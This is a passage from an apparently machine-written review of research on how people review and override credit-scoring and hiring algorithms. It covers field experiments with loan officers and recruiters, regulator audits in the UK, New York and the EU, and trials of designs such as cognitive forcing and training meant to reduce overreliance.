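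*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of how an AI persuades people, distinguishes two reasons a person may disagree with the AI. They may have missed something it detected, or they may interpret the same facts differently. The AI persuades people more easily when they have missed something. A company's log usually records only that the reviewer and the model disagreed, not why.

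### Suppliers who could adjust a credit limit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. They had over 7,000 customers each on average and subscribed to Credit2B, a credit information service. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time, and the service turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. Many suppliers restricted how far their credit staff could depart from the recommendation.

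At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The instructions told them to use it if they had "proprietary information" about a customer. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more in this group than in the other, and the risk of a debt going to a collection agency also fell more.

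The improvement came mainly from private firms without social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms with such accounts. Payment got worse where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Orders grew much more in the slider group, so suppliers may have accepted the risk of worse payment to win business, but the data did not link the extra orders to particular customers.

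Costello and colleagues think the suppliers were using private information, which would explain why the slider helped most with firms that reveal little in public. Suppliers who departed far from a customer's recommended limit were also more likely to have written a comment about that customer in the previous year. Suppliers' adjustments to a given customer's limit varied widely, with a standard deviation more than three times the mean. The researchers reasoned that suppliers would all have made the same adjustment if they were correcting the model's handling of public information.

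That last test is weaker than it looks, because the adjustments would also have varied if only some suppliers had spotted a flaw in the model and corrected for it. Suppliers also departed further from the model for new customers than for old ones. According to Costello and colleagues, suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. A credit manager who knows that the model has little data on new customers understands one of its weaknesses.

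Some suppliers seemed to know where the model was unreliable. In a survey before the experiment, one called the scores "excellent for well-established companies" but said they fell short for certain others. This supplier could have learned that from experience, without knowing how the neural network worked.

Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from how much each customer owed. This measure is imprecise, because even at suppliers without the slider, the amount owed often differed a lot from the recommended limit. Costello was also a member of Credit2B's advisory board.

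### Committees that had not yet seen the score

Lending can improve after a bank introduces credit scores, even if nobody understands them. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial at a Colombian bank where committees decide on loans to small businesses. When committees had the scores, they got more done, passed fewer decisions up to managers and made more profitable loans.

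In one version of the trial, the committees expected a score but had not received it when they made their decision. Their effort and output rose anyway. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, reported that output rose almost as much as when committees could see the score. The committees can't have learned anything about an applicant from a score they hadn't seen. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores give committees a stronger incentive to use the information they already have. The likely reason is that a manager could later compare the decision with the score.

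### Loan officers who approved what the model refused

Loan officers at a lender in Zhejiang, China, override its AI model very often. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved there in 2024, mostly to small business owners. The model, which uses more than 20,000 variables, had recommended refusing 60.9% of these loans.

For each application, the model recommends a decision, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. On average, the officers approved larger loans than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer terms.

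Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the model. As a share of each loan's amount, the gain averaged 0.2%, and the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

Even this small gain is uncertain, because nobody knows what would have happened under the model's terms. Chen and colleagues took each borrower's actual payments, scaled them to the amount the model had recommended and assumed the same chance of default. They did this even for loans the model recommended refusing, so their estimate included little of the benefit of avoiding bad borrowers. Approving a loan against the model's advice also rarely looks like a mistake, because few borrowers failed to repay the principal, partly because the lender pursues debts aggressively and may contact a borrower's relatives.

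The officers' written reasons and the circumstances of each loan are more informative. The last column of the table below shows how much more or less the officer contributed to profit than on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that family members would support the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 |
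| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind on the day's approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Borrower had loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer requested documents the model had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |

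Most of the helpful reasons seem to be private information, such as a son's willingness to repay his father's debt, which is not in any database. But one officer wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. The debts were presumably already among the model's inputs, and the officer added the reason for the increase. As with the parent on leave, the officer needed both a new fact and some idea of how the model would treat the debt figure without it.

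The lower part of the table suggests that officers often didn't know when to leave the model's recommendation alone. Chen and colleagues argue that models have the greatest advantage with complicated borrowers, such as those who already have loans elsewhere. The officers' screen tags these borrowers, but officers did worst on their loans. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. One officer told them that people with over a decade in the job judge borrowers better than the model does.

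Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found a similar weakness in a randomised experiment on car loans, although either a person or an algorithm set the terms and neither reviewed the other's work. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than those set by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for banks that let the model decide the easy cases and send the difficult ones to an analyst.

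Chen and colleagues also count it as algorithm aversion when an officer asks for documents that the model has already processed. That seems harsh, since an officer who rereads a bank statement may be looking for a wrong entry, which is part of a reviewer's job. The effect was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for all the other factors.

In July 2024 the lender began evaluating officers on default rates as well as the number of loans they approved. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and shared origins did less harm. But the losses that Chen and colleagues link to algorithm aversion grew. Officers apparently tried harder to choose good borrowers but didn't get better at judging when the model was right.

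### Refused applicants and selective observation

Privacy law forbids the Chinese lender from keeping information about refused applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison, since officers rarely refuse anyone the model approves, so the missing cases are ones that both refused. But those cases are essential for judging whether officers can tell the model's good refusals from its bad ones.

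A lender learns whether a decision was right only for the people it accepts, a problem called selective observation. Suppose the model recommends refusing 100 applicants at each of two branches. At each branch, the officer approves 20 of them anyway, and 15 of the 20 repay.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model would refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Approved by the officer | 20 | 20 |
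| Repaid | 15 | 15 |
| Would have repaid, among the 80 refused (unknown to the bank) | 60 | 35 |

The bank's records for the two officers are identical. But at branch A, 75 of the 100 applicants would have repaid, so the officer did no better than if they had chosen 20 at random. At branch B, only 50 would have repaid, so the officer chose much better than chance. In signal detection terms, the officer at branch A has a sensitivity (d′) of 0 and the officer at branch B has a sensitivity of about 0.76, but the bank can't calculate either figure.

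Random assignment can recover some of the missing information. The Chinese lender assigns applications to officers at random, so each officer should get a similar mix. Suppose a strict officer approves 20 of 100 applicants whom the model would refuse, and 17 repay. A lenient officer approves 30 of a similar 100, and 22 repay. If the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did, only 5 of the 10 extra borrowers repaid. The lender must still count its refusals to use this method, and it learns nothing about applicants whom even the lenient officer would refuse. Some digital lenders have gone further by temporarily approving all applicants, or by approving a random share of those their model would have rejected.

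### Separating information from explanation

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied evaluators who worked on loan applications alongside an algorithm. The researchers separately varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but *The Power of Disagreement* found that this difference didn't improve the results. They chose better moments to disagree when the algorithm's output seemed contradictory. A hypothetical example is a recommendation to refuse a loan, with a steady job and low debts listed as the main factors.

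Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a small number of cases, because the algorithm was already highly accurate. Showing evaluators its rationale made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. These overrides prevented some wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

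This is the closest that field evidence comes to showing that reviewers can correct a model because they understand something about it. But the understanding they needed was quite narrow. An evaluator doesn't need to know how the model weighs debts against income to see that the stated reasons don't fit the recommendation. Some errors, such as a wrong weight for missed payments, may also leave no visible contradiction.

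In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang also describe a two-stage experiment they ran with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who got only a large amount of information, or only explanations, did not improve on the machine's decisions. When evaluators got both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the machine decided alone, and gender gaps also shrank.

Neither the large amount of information about applicants nor the explanations of the machine helped evaluators without the other. In Lu and Zhang's account, evaluators who had both connected newly prominent features with others they had overlooked, some of which could help correct the machine's mistakes. If so, an explanation is useful mainly because it shows a reviewer where to look in the file.

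These results are more encouraging than the laboratory finding that highlighted words did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. But two researchers worked on both field experiments, and better decisions are only indirect evidence that the evaluators understood the model. Lenders elsewhere would need to repeat the experiments, preferably also asking the evaluators a few questions about the model.

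*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a German experiment on investment advice, not lending, with a large savings bank whose customers could invest in personal loans. When bankers had the final say over an AI's advice, they changed its recommendations, but the average quality of the advice stayed the same. Customers still followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, apparently because they trusted it more. They benefited from doing so. In credit decisions, the same reaction would support Green's objection that human review can make a system look safer without making it more accurate.

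### Managers who overruled a job test

The best-known study of overrides in hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, predates language models. It covers 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

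After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. If managers had mostly made exceptions because they knew something useful that the test missed, more exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

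The data also include some of the applicants managers rejected, because managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired that person later. These employees tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. The comparison leaves out green applicants who were never hired, and length of employment is only one measure of a good hire.

The study doesn't show whether the managers misunderstood the test. They might have overruled it for reasons unrelated to how well they understood it, such as a preference for a friend's relative or a bad interview.

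### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters can improve on a model's results without understanding it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies gender balance at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for candidates to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have started with a list of AI recommendations, which they can use or skip before searching the database themselves. The data cover 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts with candidates between April 2023 and July 2025.

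Kaya and Bogers measured whether qualified women and men were equally likely to end up on a list. The AI's lists were less balanced than lists made by recruiters who searched without it. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

The recruiters probably did not achieve this by correcting for the gender imbalance in the AI's recommendations, which they would have had trouble seeing because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results. Perhaps they got ideas for a wider search from the recommendations.

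The vacancies also differed between the groups. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the AI may not have caused the better balance. Jobindex also doesn't know which candidates the employers hired, only how they responded to the recruiter, and 71% did not respond.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, where AI conducted interviews and human recruiters made the hiring decisions. Applicants the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers than those a person interviewed, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. The recruiters had no score to override in this comparison. Their decisions seem to have improved because the AI's interviews gave them better information about the applicants, and they did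 not need to understand a scoring model to use it.

### What a log would have to record

A bank or employer that wanted to infer comprehension from its own files would have to record much more than these companies did. At a minimum, it would need:

- the score, the version of the model, and the explanation on the reviewer's screen;
- the reviewer's own judgment before seeing the score, at least for a sample of files;
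- the reason for each override, the source of any new fact, and whether the model already had that fact;
- the reviewer's prediction of how the score would change if one entry were different, again for a sample;
- what happened to a random sample of applicants whom the company would normally have refused.

With such a log, the company could rerun the model with the facts the reviewer added. For the parent on leave, an analyst might have noted the usual income, which the model lacked. With that figure, the model approves the loan, as the analyst did.

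If the model still recommends refusal, an analyst who overrides it either disagrees with how it weighs the facts or knows something it doesn't take as an input, such as a son's promise to help. The analyst's written reason should show which. A disagreement about weighting could come from an understanding of the model's weaknesses or from a mistaken belief about them. To find out, the company would have to check whether these overrides turned out well, and whether the analysts who made the good ones could also predict the model's scores.

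Few overrides would be left for this check. Suppose an analyst overrides the model 25 times in 200 files, and 13 of those overrides rest on new facts. If 9 of the remaining 12 turn out to be right, that could still be luck, because someone with a 50% chance of being right each time would do at least as well in about 7% of such samples. The bank would have to collect files for many months to get enough overrides, and the model might change in the meantime.

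## Interviews and inspections in workplaces

Researchers have interviewed reviewers, and regulators have examined the companies that make and use the tools, to learn things that a company's log of overrides doesn't show. These include whether a recruiter read a CV or only an AI summary of it, and whether a loan analyst felt free to disagree with the score.

### Recruiters who believed they had the final say

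In 2021, Lan Li and colleagues interviewed recruiting professionals about AI for screening applicants, focusing on obstacles to adopting it. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), by Surati, Bellini and Black, draws on interviews from September to December 2025 with 22 people who hire staff in the United States. Many felt that they had to use generative AI whether or not it helped.

Most participants were recruiters or recruitment directors, and the 16 who reported their experience had between one and 27 years. Participants used ChatGPT and similar chatbots, often together with specialised tools that search for candidates or record interviews.

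Interviewees overwhelmingly said that they alone controlled hiring decisions. One recruitment director said, "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring." But his team used Google's Gemini to transcribe conversations with hiring managers about a vacancy and turn them into interview questions and criteria for rating candidates. He said the results needed little further work.

Another director used AI to find patterns among the people his company had talked to, describe an ideal candidate, and draft the job description and interview plan. A third participant had a note-taking tool summarise each candidate's answers and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely looked at them.

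A senior recruiter let an AI agent screen applicants and moved the 15% it approved to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had the power to change the outcome but probably not the knowledge to see when she should. If she looked only at the approved applicants, she could not find good ones among the other 85%.

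### Why understanding the final score is not enough

The recruitment director with the Gemini rubrics also said that his team had used one without checking it. The seventh item didn't belong in the rubric, and the interviewers hadn't asked the candidates about it, so the rankings came out wrong.

A recruiter can understand exactly how a score is calculated and still pick the wrong person by following it. Suppose a rubric has seven items worth up to five points each, and the seventh has nothing to do with the job. One candidate gets 24 points on the six relevant items and none on the seventh. Another gets 21 points on the relevant items and five on the seventh, and wins 26 to 24. The recruiter can check this addition in seconds, predict the total for any new candidate, and say that the first candidate needed three more points on item seven to win.

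Summaries are harder to check because a hiring manager who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. If a candidate described running a large project and the tool omitted it, the manager would see a candidate without that experience unless they opened the transcript.

AI-written summaries and rubrics undermine one of the better ways to measure reliance on a model, which is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see its score. A first judgment based on them isn't independent of AI. A tester would have to give some reviewers the original CV or transcript and compare their decisions with those of reviewers who got the summary.

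Bias is also harder to test for. Researchers can swap the name on a CV to see whether a model's recommendation changes, but a rubric that a model writes before anyone applies has no name to swap. Surati and colleagues note that researchers lack good tools to trace how such intermediate texts affect a final decision. They also argue that laws on automated decisions may not cover this kind of influence, since a recruiter can truthfully say that a person made the decision.

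The interviews show that AI had many opportunities to influence hiring, but not how often it changed who got a job. Surati and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not watch them work or compare the summaries with the transcripts. Some of the influence may have been good. One chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the person, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well on take-home assessments.

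### Pressure, skills and time

Much of the pressure to use AI came from employers. One participant's company had set every department a goal of using AI to be more productive in the coming year. Another participant said their company was asking staff to use it. The chief executive, however, was under pressure from a coworker to get a company ChatGPT account, and she wasn't sure they needed one.

Participants believed that chatbots had made applying so easy that people no longer ruled themselves out, and one complained of salespeople applying for a content editor's job. The volume of applications added to the pressure on recruiters, who turned to automatic filters to cope. Recruiters also became suspicious of CVs that matched the job description too well, and one treated words in bold as a warning sign.

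A recruiter who distrusts a perfect match may be correcting for a weakness in the software, since both platforms in Privacy International's tests tended to favour CVs written by ChatGPT. But bold type is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote a CV, because many people who write their own CVs use bold type too. Several participants said they had gone back to gut instinct and to judging whether someone would fit the company's culture. One admitted that this left a lot of room for her own bias.

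Surati and colleagues also report signs that recruiters were losing skills. The chief executive no longer wanted to read CVs in full and compared doing so to reading a book. A recruiter who had ChatGPT write her screening questions said she would know much more if someone trained her on the technologies she was hiring for, but for now "I'm just reading from a prompter." A recruiter with one year's experience worried that she would be unable to do her job without ChatGPT, and couldn't name a task she shouldn't give it.

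The newest recruiters may never have had these skills to lose. That could matter more for review than losing them, since someone who has never screened CVs by hand has little to compare the AI's choices with. But nobody tested the participants' skills before or after they adopted AI, so the evidence is their own impressions. Some also reported learning from AI, including one who could now write a spreadsheet formula that ChatGPT had taught her.

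Participants gave mixed accounts of whether AI saved them time. According to the paper's abstract, they reported only marginal gains in efficiency, but one said AI saved 60% of the day, and the senior recruiter with the AI agent said it helped massively. Others described extra work, such as investigating whether an applicant was real, or writing two paragraphs of instructions for something they could have read themselves in the same time.

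The claim that AI had not improved hiring overall is based largely on one recruiter's account. She said that nobody's placement numbers had risen sharply, and that employers were seeing a lot of turnover among people who had relied on AI to get hired. She may be right, but she could hardly know this for the whole industry, and Surati and colleagues had no placement or turnover figures to check it against. They mostly report that "many" or "several" participants held a view, without giving a count.

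The sample also limits what the study can show. Surati and colleagues wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found three more participants through acquaintances and referrals. Everyone had to have used generative AI in hiring, so the sample excludes recruiters who had never used it or had given it up long before. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. When asking about loss of skill and the benefits of AI, the interviewers presented AI use as normal to help participants speak frankly. That probably reduced the temptation to give the approved answer, but it may also have encouraged some participants to agree that their skills had declined.

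### Who can change a loan decision in Germany

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the project that included the German bank interviews from the first section. The team held 13 interviews with 19 experts about consumer loans of up to about a million euros. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers, researchers, and people from SCHUFA and the financial regulator.

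| Person | Cases | What they see | What they may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-desk advisor | Applications made in a branch | The applicant in person, the credit score and the traffic light | The data entered; whether to ask for manual handling |
| Risk analyst | Mainly yellow lights | The financial data and additional criteria | The decision itself, largely independently of the system |
| Management, with IT staff | No individual cases | Economic conditions, legal limits and the bank's goals | The rules behind the traffic light |

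It is not entirely clear how much freedom front-desk staff have. According to HIIG's summary, they have no say over a clear green or red light. But Züger and colleagues write that a green light means staff should "generally" approve the loan, and that staff can depart from the recommendation or bypass the system in special circumstances. The rules may vary between banks. An adviser may also need a colleague's cooperation, as with the mortgage for parents on leave.

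Another adviser described a man who had taken a severance payment and whose pension was due to start in ten months. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system had no place for this information, so it treated him as having no income. Züger and colleagues propose calling what staff do in such cases the "special case handling role", which they think earlier lists of human roles had missed.

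Züger and colleagues noticed that staff who worked closely with the system often wrongly called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. The adviser also called it AI, although he knew exactly where it would fail and why. Even some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what the technology could do.

This is unusually good evidence about understanding in a workplace, because the staff's belief could be checked and was wrong. Züger and colleagues consider it essential for reviewers to know which kind of system they have. The adviser's example suggests that reviewers can sometimes spot an error without knowing this, but the knowledge matters more for predicting how the system will handle later cases. An adviser who thinks the system learns from its mistakes may expect it to treat the next early retiree better, but a fixed rule will produce the same refusal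 until a manager changes it.

Pay and fear of blame can also affect whether an analyst acts on a doubt. Züger and colleagues expect an analyst whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts to be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the amount lent. Analysts who face serious consequences for a single bad decision may stick to the recommendation, because the bank will blame them if they override it and the loan fails. Experience can improve analysts' judgment but can also bias it. One interviewee had often seen colleagues turn down a sound business customer because another borrower in the same industry had once defaulted.

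Experts believe these factors affect the quality of decisions, but Züger and colleagues did not assess any decisions, so they can't say how much each factor matters or whether analysts who understand the system better make fewer mistakes. The interviewees also had reasons to stress the value of human judgment, since many of them were employed to exercise it. Neither this study nor the American one timed anyone's work or counted their files, so neither gives a reliable figure for how long a reviewer spends on a case.

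### Audits of the companies that make hiring tools

Inspectors have an advantage over interviewers because they can ask for documents. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), covers tools that search for, screen and select candidates, but not generative AI. The ICO examined ten areas, including whether people meaningfully checked the AI and its outputs.

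The auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed the providers' compliance and technical staff. These methods can show whether a provider has a procedure for human checks, but not whether the recruiters who work for its customers understand a match score, because the audit didn't include those recruiters.

The audits found problems that would leave recruiters poorly informed. Some tools guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name. Some providers had not tested accuracy properly, and some tried to pass all legal responsibility to the recruiters while giving them vague contracts. The ICO told providers to offer recruiters technical information about the AI or its logic without waiting to be asked. It made 296 recommendations in total, of which the companies accepted 97% fully and the rest in part.

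### What the ICO found at employers

The ICO then looked at the employers and published its findings, together with draft guidance, on 31 March 2026, according to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026).

Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. The ICO concluded that in practice many were making solely automated decisions, because managers routinely skipped low scorers. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when applications piled up.

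Surati and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and practice among American recruiters. The finding is more credible because two studies in different countries, one of individuals and one of organisations, produced much the same result. But both relied on volunteers, and the ICO stressed that its work was "not an audit or investigation". The ICO also examined hiring processes, not outcomes, so its work doesn't show how many good candidates the managers overlooked.

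The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. If that is accurate, many applicants are rejected without any human review, so whether reviewers understand the model is irrelevant to their cases.

Some managers may know more about a tool than their behaviour suggests. Employers set the weights for traits such as adaptability, and hiring managers sometimes help configure the model. The ICO reasonably doesn't count this as human involvement in a decision, because it happens long before anyone applies. But a manager who chose the weights might understand a score better than a colleague who reads every file without knowing them.

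The ICO's test of human involvement includes the reviewer's competence, but its evidence was mostly about authority and habits, such as which candidates a manager looked at. The report describes no attempt to find out whether managers could explain a score or recognise a wrong one. Employers must now either involve a person meaningfully in the decision on every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions, and the ICO has committed to holding them to account if they do neither.

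### An audit of the inspectors in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit every year and to tell candidates about the tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of whether the city enforced this law effectively between July 2023 and June 2025.

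The comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found one. These violations were not proven, but a few borderline cases would not explain a difference this large.

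The city had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Any inspection that starts from what companies publish has this weakness, because the inspector has nothing to check if an employer doesn't disclose its tool.

The comptroller was auditing a city agency, so had no reason to test what recruiters understood. Local Law 144 covers notices and bias audits, so an employer could comply fully even if none of its recruiters knew what the score meant.

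### The European action planned for 2027

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, announced on 11 November 2026 that its joint enforcement action in 2027 will cover automated recruitment, focusing on tools that screen candidates. Regulators that choose to take part will examine applicants' right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and their right to find out about such decisions.

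European regulators have shown they will punish full automation. In October 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost 825 million euros because the company's software had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or poor reviews. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has appealed. Recruitment cases will often be harder, because a manager usually approves the software's decision and the regulator has to work out whether the manager exercised any judgment.

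The regulators have not yet published a common method. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy software, predicts a questionnaire or an audit guide. It advises employers to collect evidence of how often reviewers depart from the recommendation, how long they take, and whether they can see the underlying data.

Records of override rates and review times would be more useful than a policy document. They could show, for example, that a manager rejected 300 people in ten minutes and clearly hadn't read their applications. But they can't show whether a slower reviewer understood the score. A questionnaire to employers could collect the same assurances that the ICO heard in the UK. Regulators would learn more by going through some rejected applications with a few recruiters and asking why each candidate got that score and what would have changed it.

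## Trials of ways to improve review

To improve review, a bank or employer can change when reviewers see the score, make them slow down, or train them better. Researchers have tested several such remedies, but seldom on working reviewers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) examined 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them used members of the public or online workers as participants.

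### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual results vary).

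People working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). For choices among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, the loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27). Combining the two improved on people's results when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), as with the invented analyst who lowered a model's accuracy from 90% to 85.5%. Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference on average.

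The same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find and read new studies. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35), although fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included results for the AI alone. The update covers only generative AI, so its results apply more to recruiters who use a chatbot than to loan officers who use a scorecard.

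In the newer studies, AI assistance improved people's performance more when it included explanations. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the studies that used them may have differed from the others in other ways. Even when AI assistance improves people's performance, they may still do no better than the AI alone.

Explanations may help mainly when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. A loan explanation that names a missed payment and links to the bank statement would probably meet this condition. A paragraph praising a candidate's leadership would not, because the recruiter would have to read the whole CV to check it.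 Gaube and colleagues cite a personnel selection experiment by Cecil and colleagues (2024) in which explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

### Judging the application before seeing the score

Reviewers who judge an application before seeing the model's advice may be less likely to adopt its opinion, and will notice when it differs from their own. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, all participants judged each application before seeing the AI's advice, but those given explanations still relied too much on wrong advice. Judging first therefore didn't eliminate the problem. The experiment can't show whether it reduced the problem, because no participants saw the advice straight away.

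Having people make their own prediction before seeing the model's didn't solve the problem in Green and Chen's experiment either. As in the other versions of the experiment, people didn't rely on the model more when it performed better, and they responded to it with racial bias.

Judging first is expensive because someone has to read every file, which would take the employer with 10,000 applications more than 800 hours.

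Another option is to keep the reviewer's first judgment instead of letting them revise it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent judgments over giving people advice. Suppose a credit model is right 90% of the time, analysts are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the bank accepts every decision on which the model and the analyst agree, and asks a second analyst to decide the other 26%, accuracy rises to 92.8%. If the analysts are right only 75% of the time, the bank gains nothing over using the model alone. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since people and models that see the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes.

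### Prompts that force people to think

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that interrupt a quick decision and make a person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 online workers. The task was about nutrition, not lending or hiring. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

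In one design, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

| | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
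|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced to think | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes but did not improve their overall results. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without an AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time if they were forced to think and 72% if they were not. Those who were forced to think probably rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

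If forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the model is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a credit model that is wrong 10% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by between 2 and 3 points. This is a rough calculation from a different task, but a bank should check for the same effect before it adds a delay to every file.

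The delay would add 100 minutes to an analyst's work over 200 files. Staff might also dislike it, since participants found the forcing designs more complex and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, so a bank might see most of the improvement in analysts who already tend to think hard. Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the AI better.

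Later results from medicine are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The three forcing designs it tested failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. But *First Impressions* (2026) reports that explanations combined with guided reflection made people more accurate and less reliant on wrong advice in a diabetes prediction task.

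### Training in the model's weaknesses

Training could help reviewers recognise the kinds of case in which a model tends to fail. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI's limitations reduced overreliance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends showing staff examples of the system's failures. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it bases this recommendation on research into industrial process control, where people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias.

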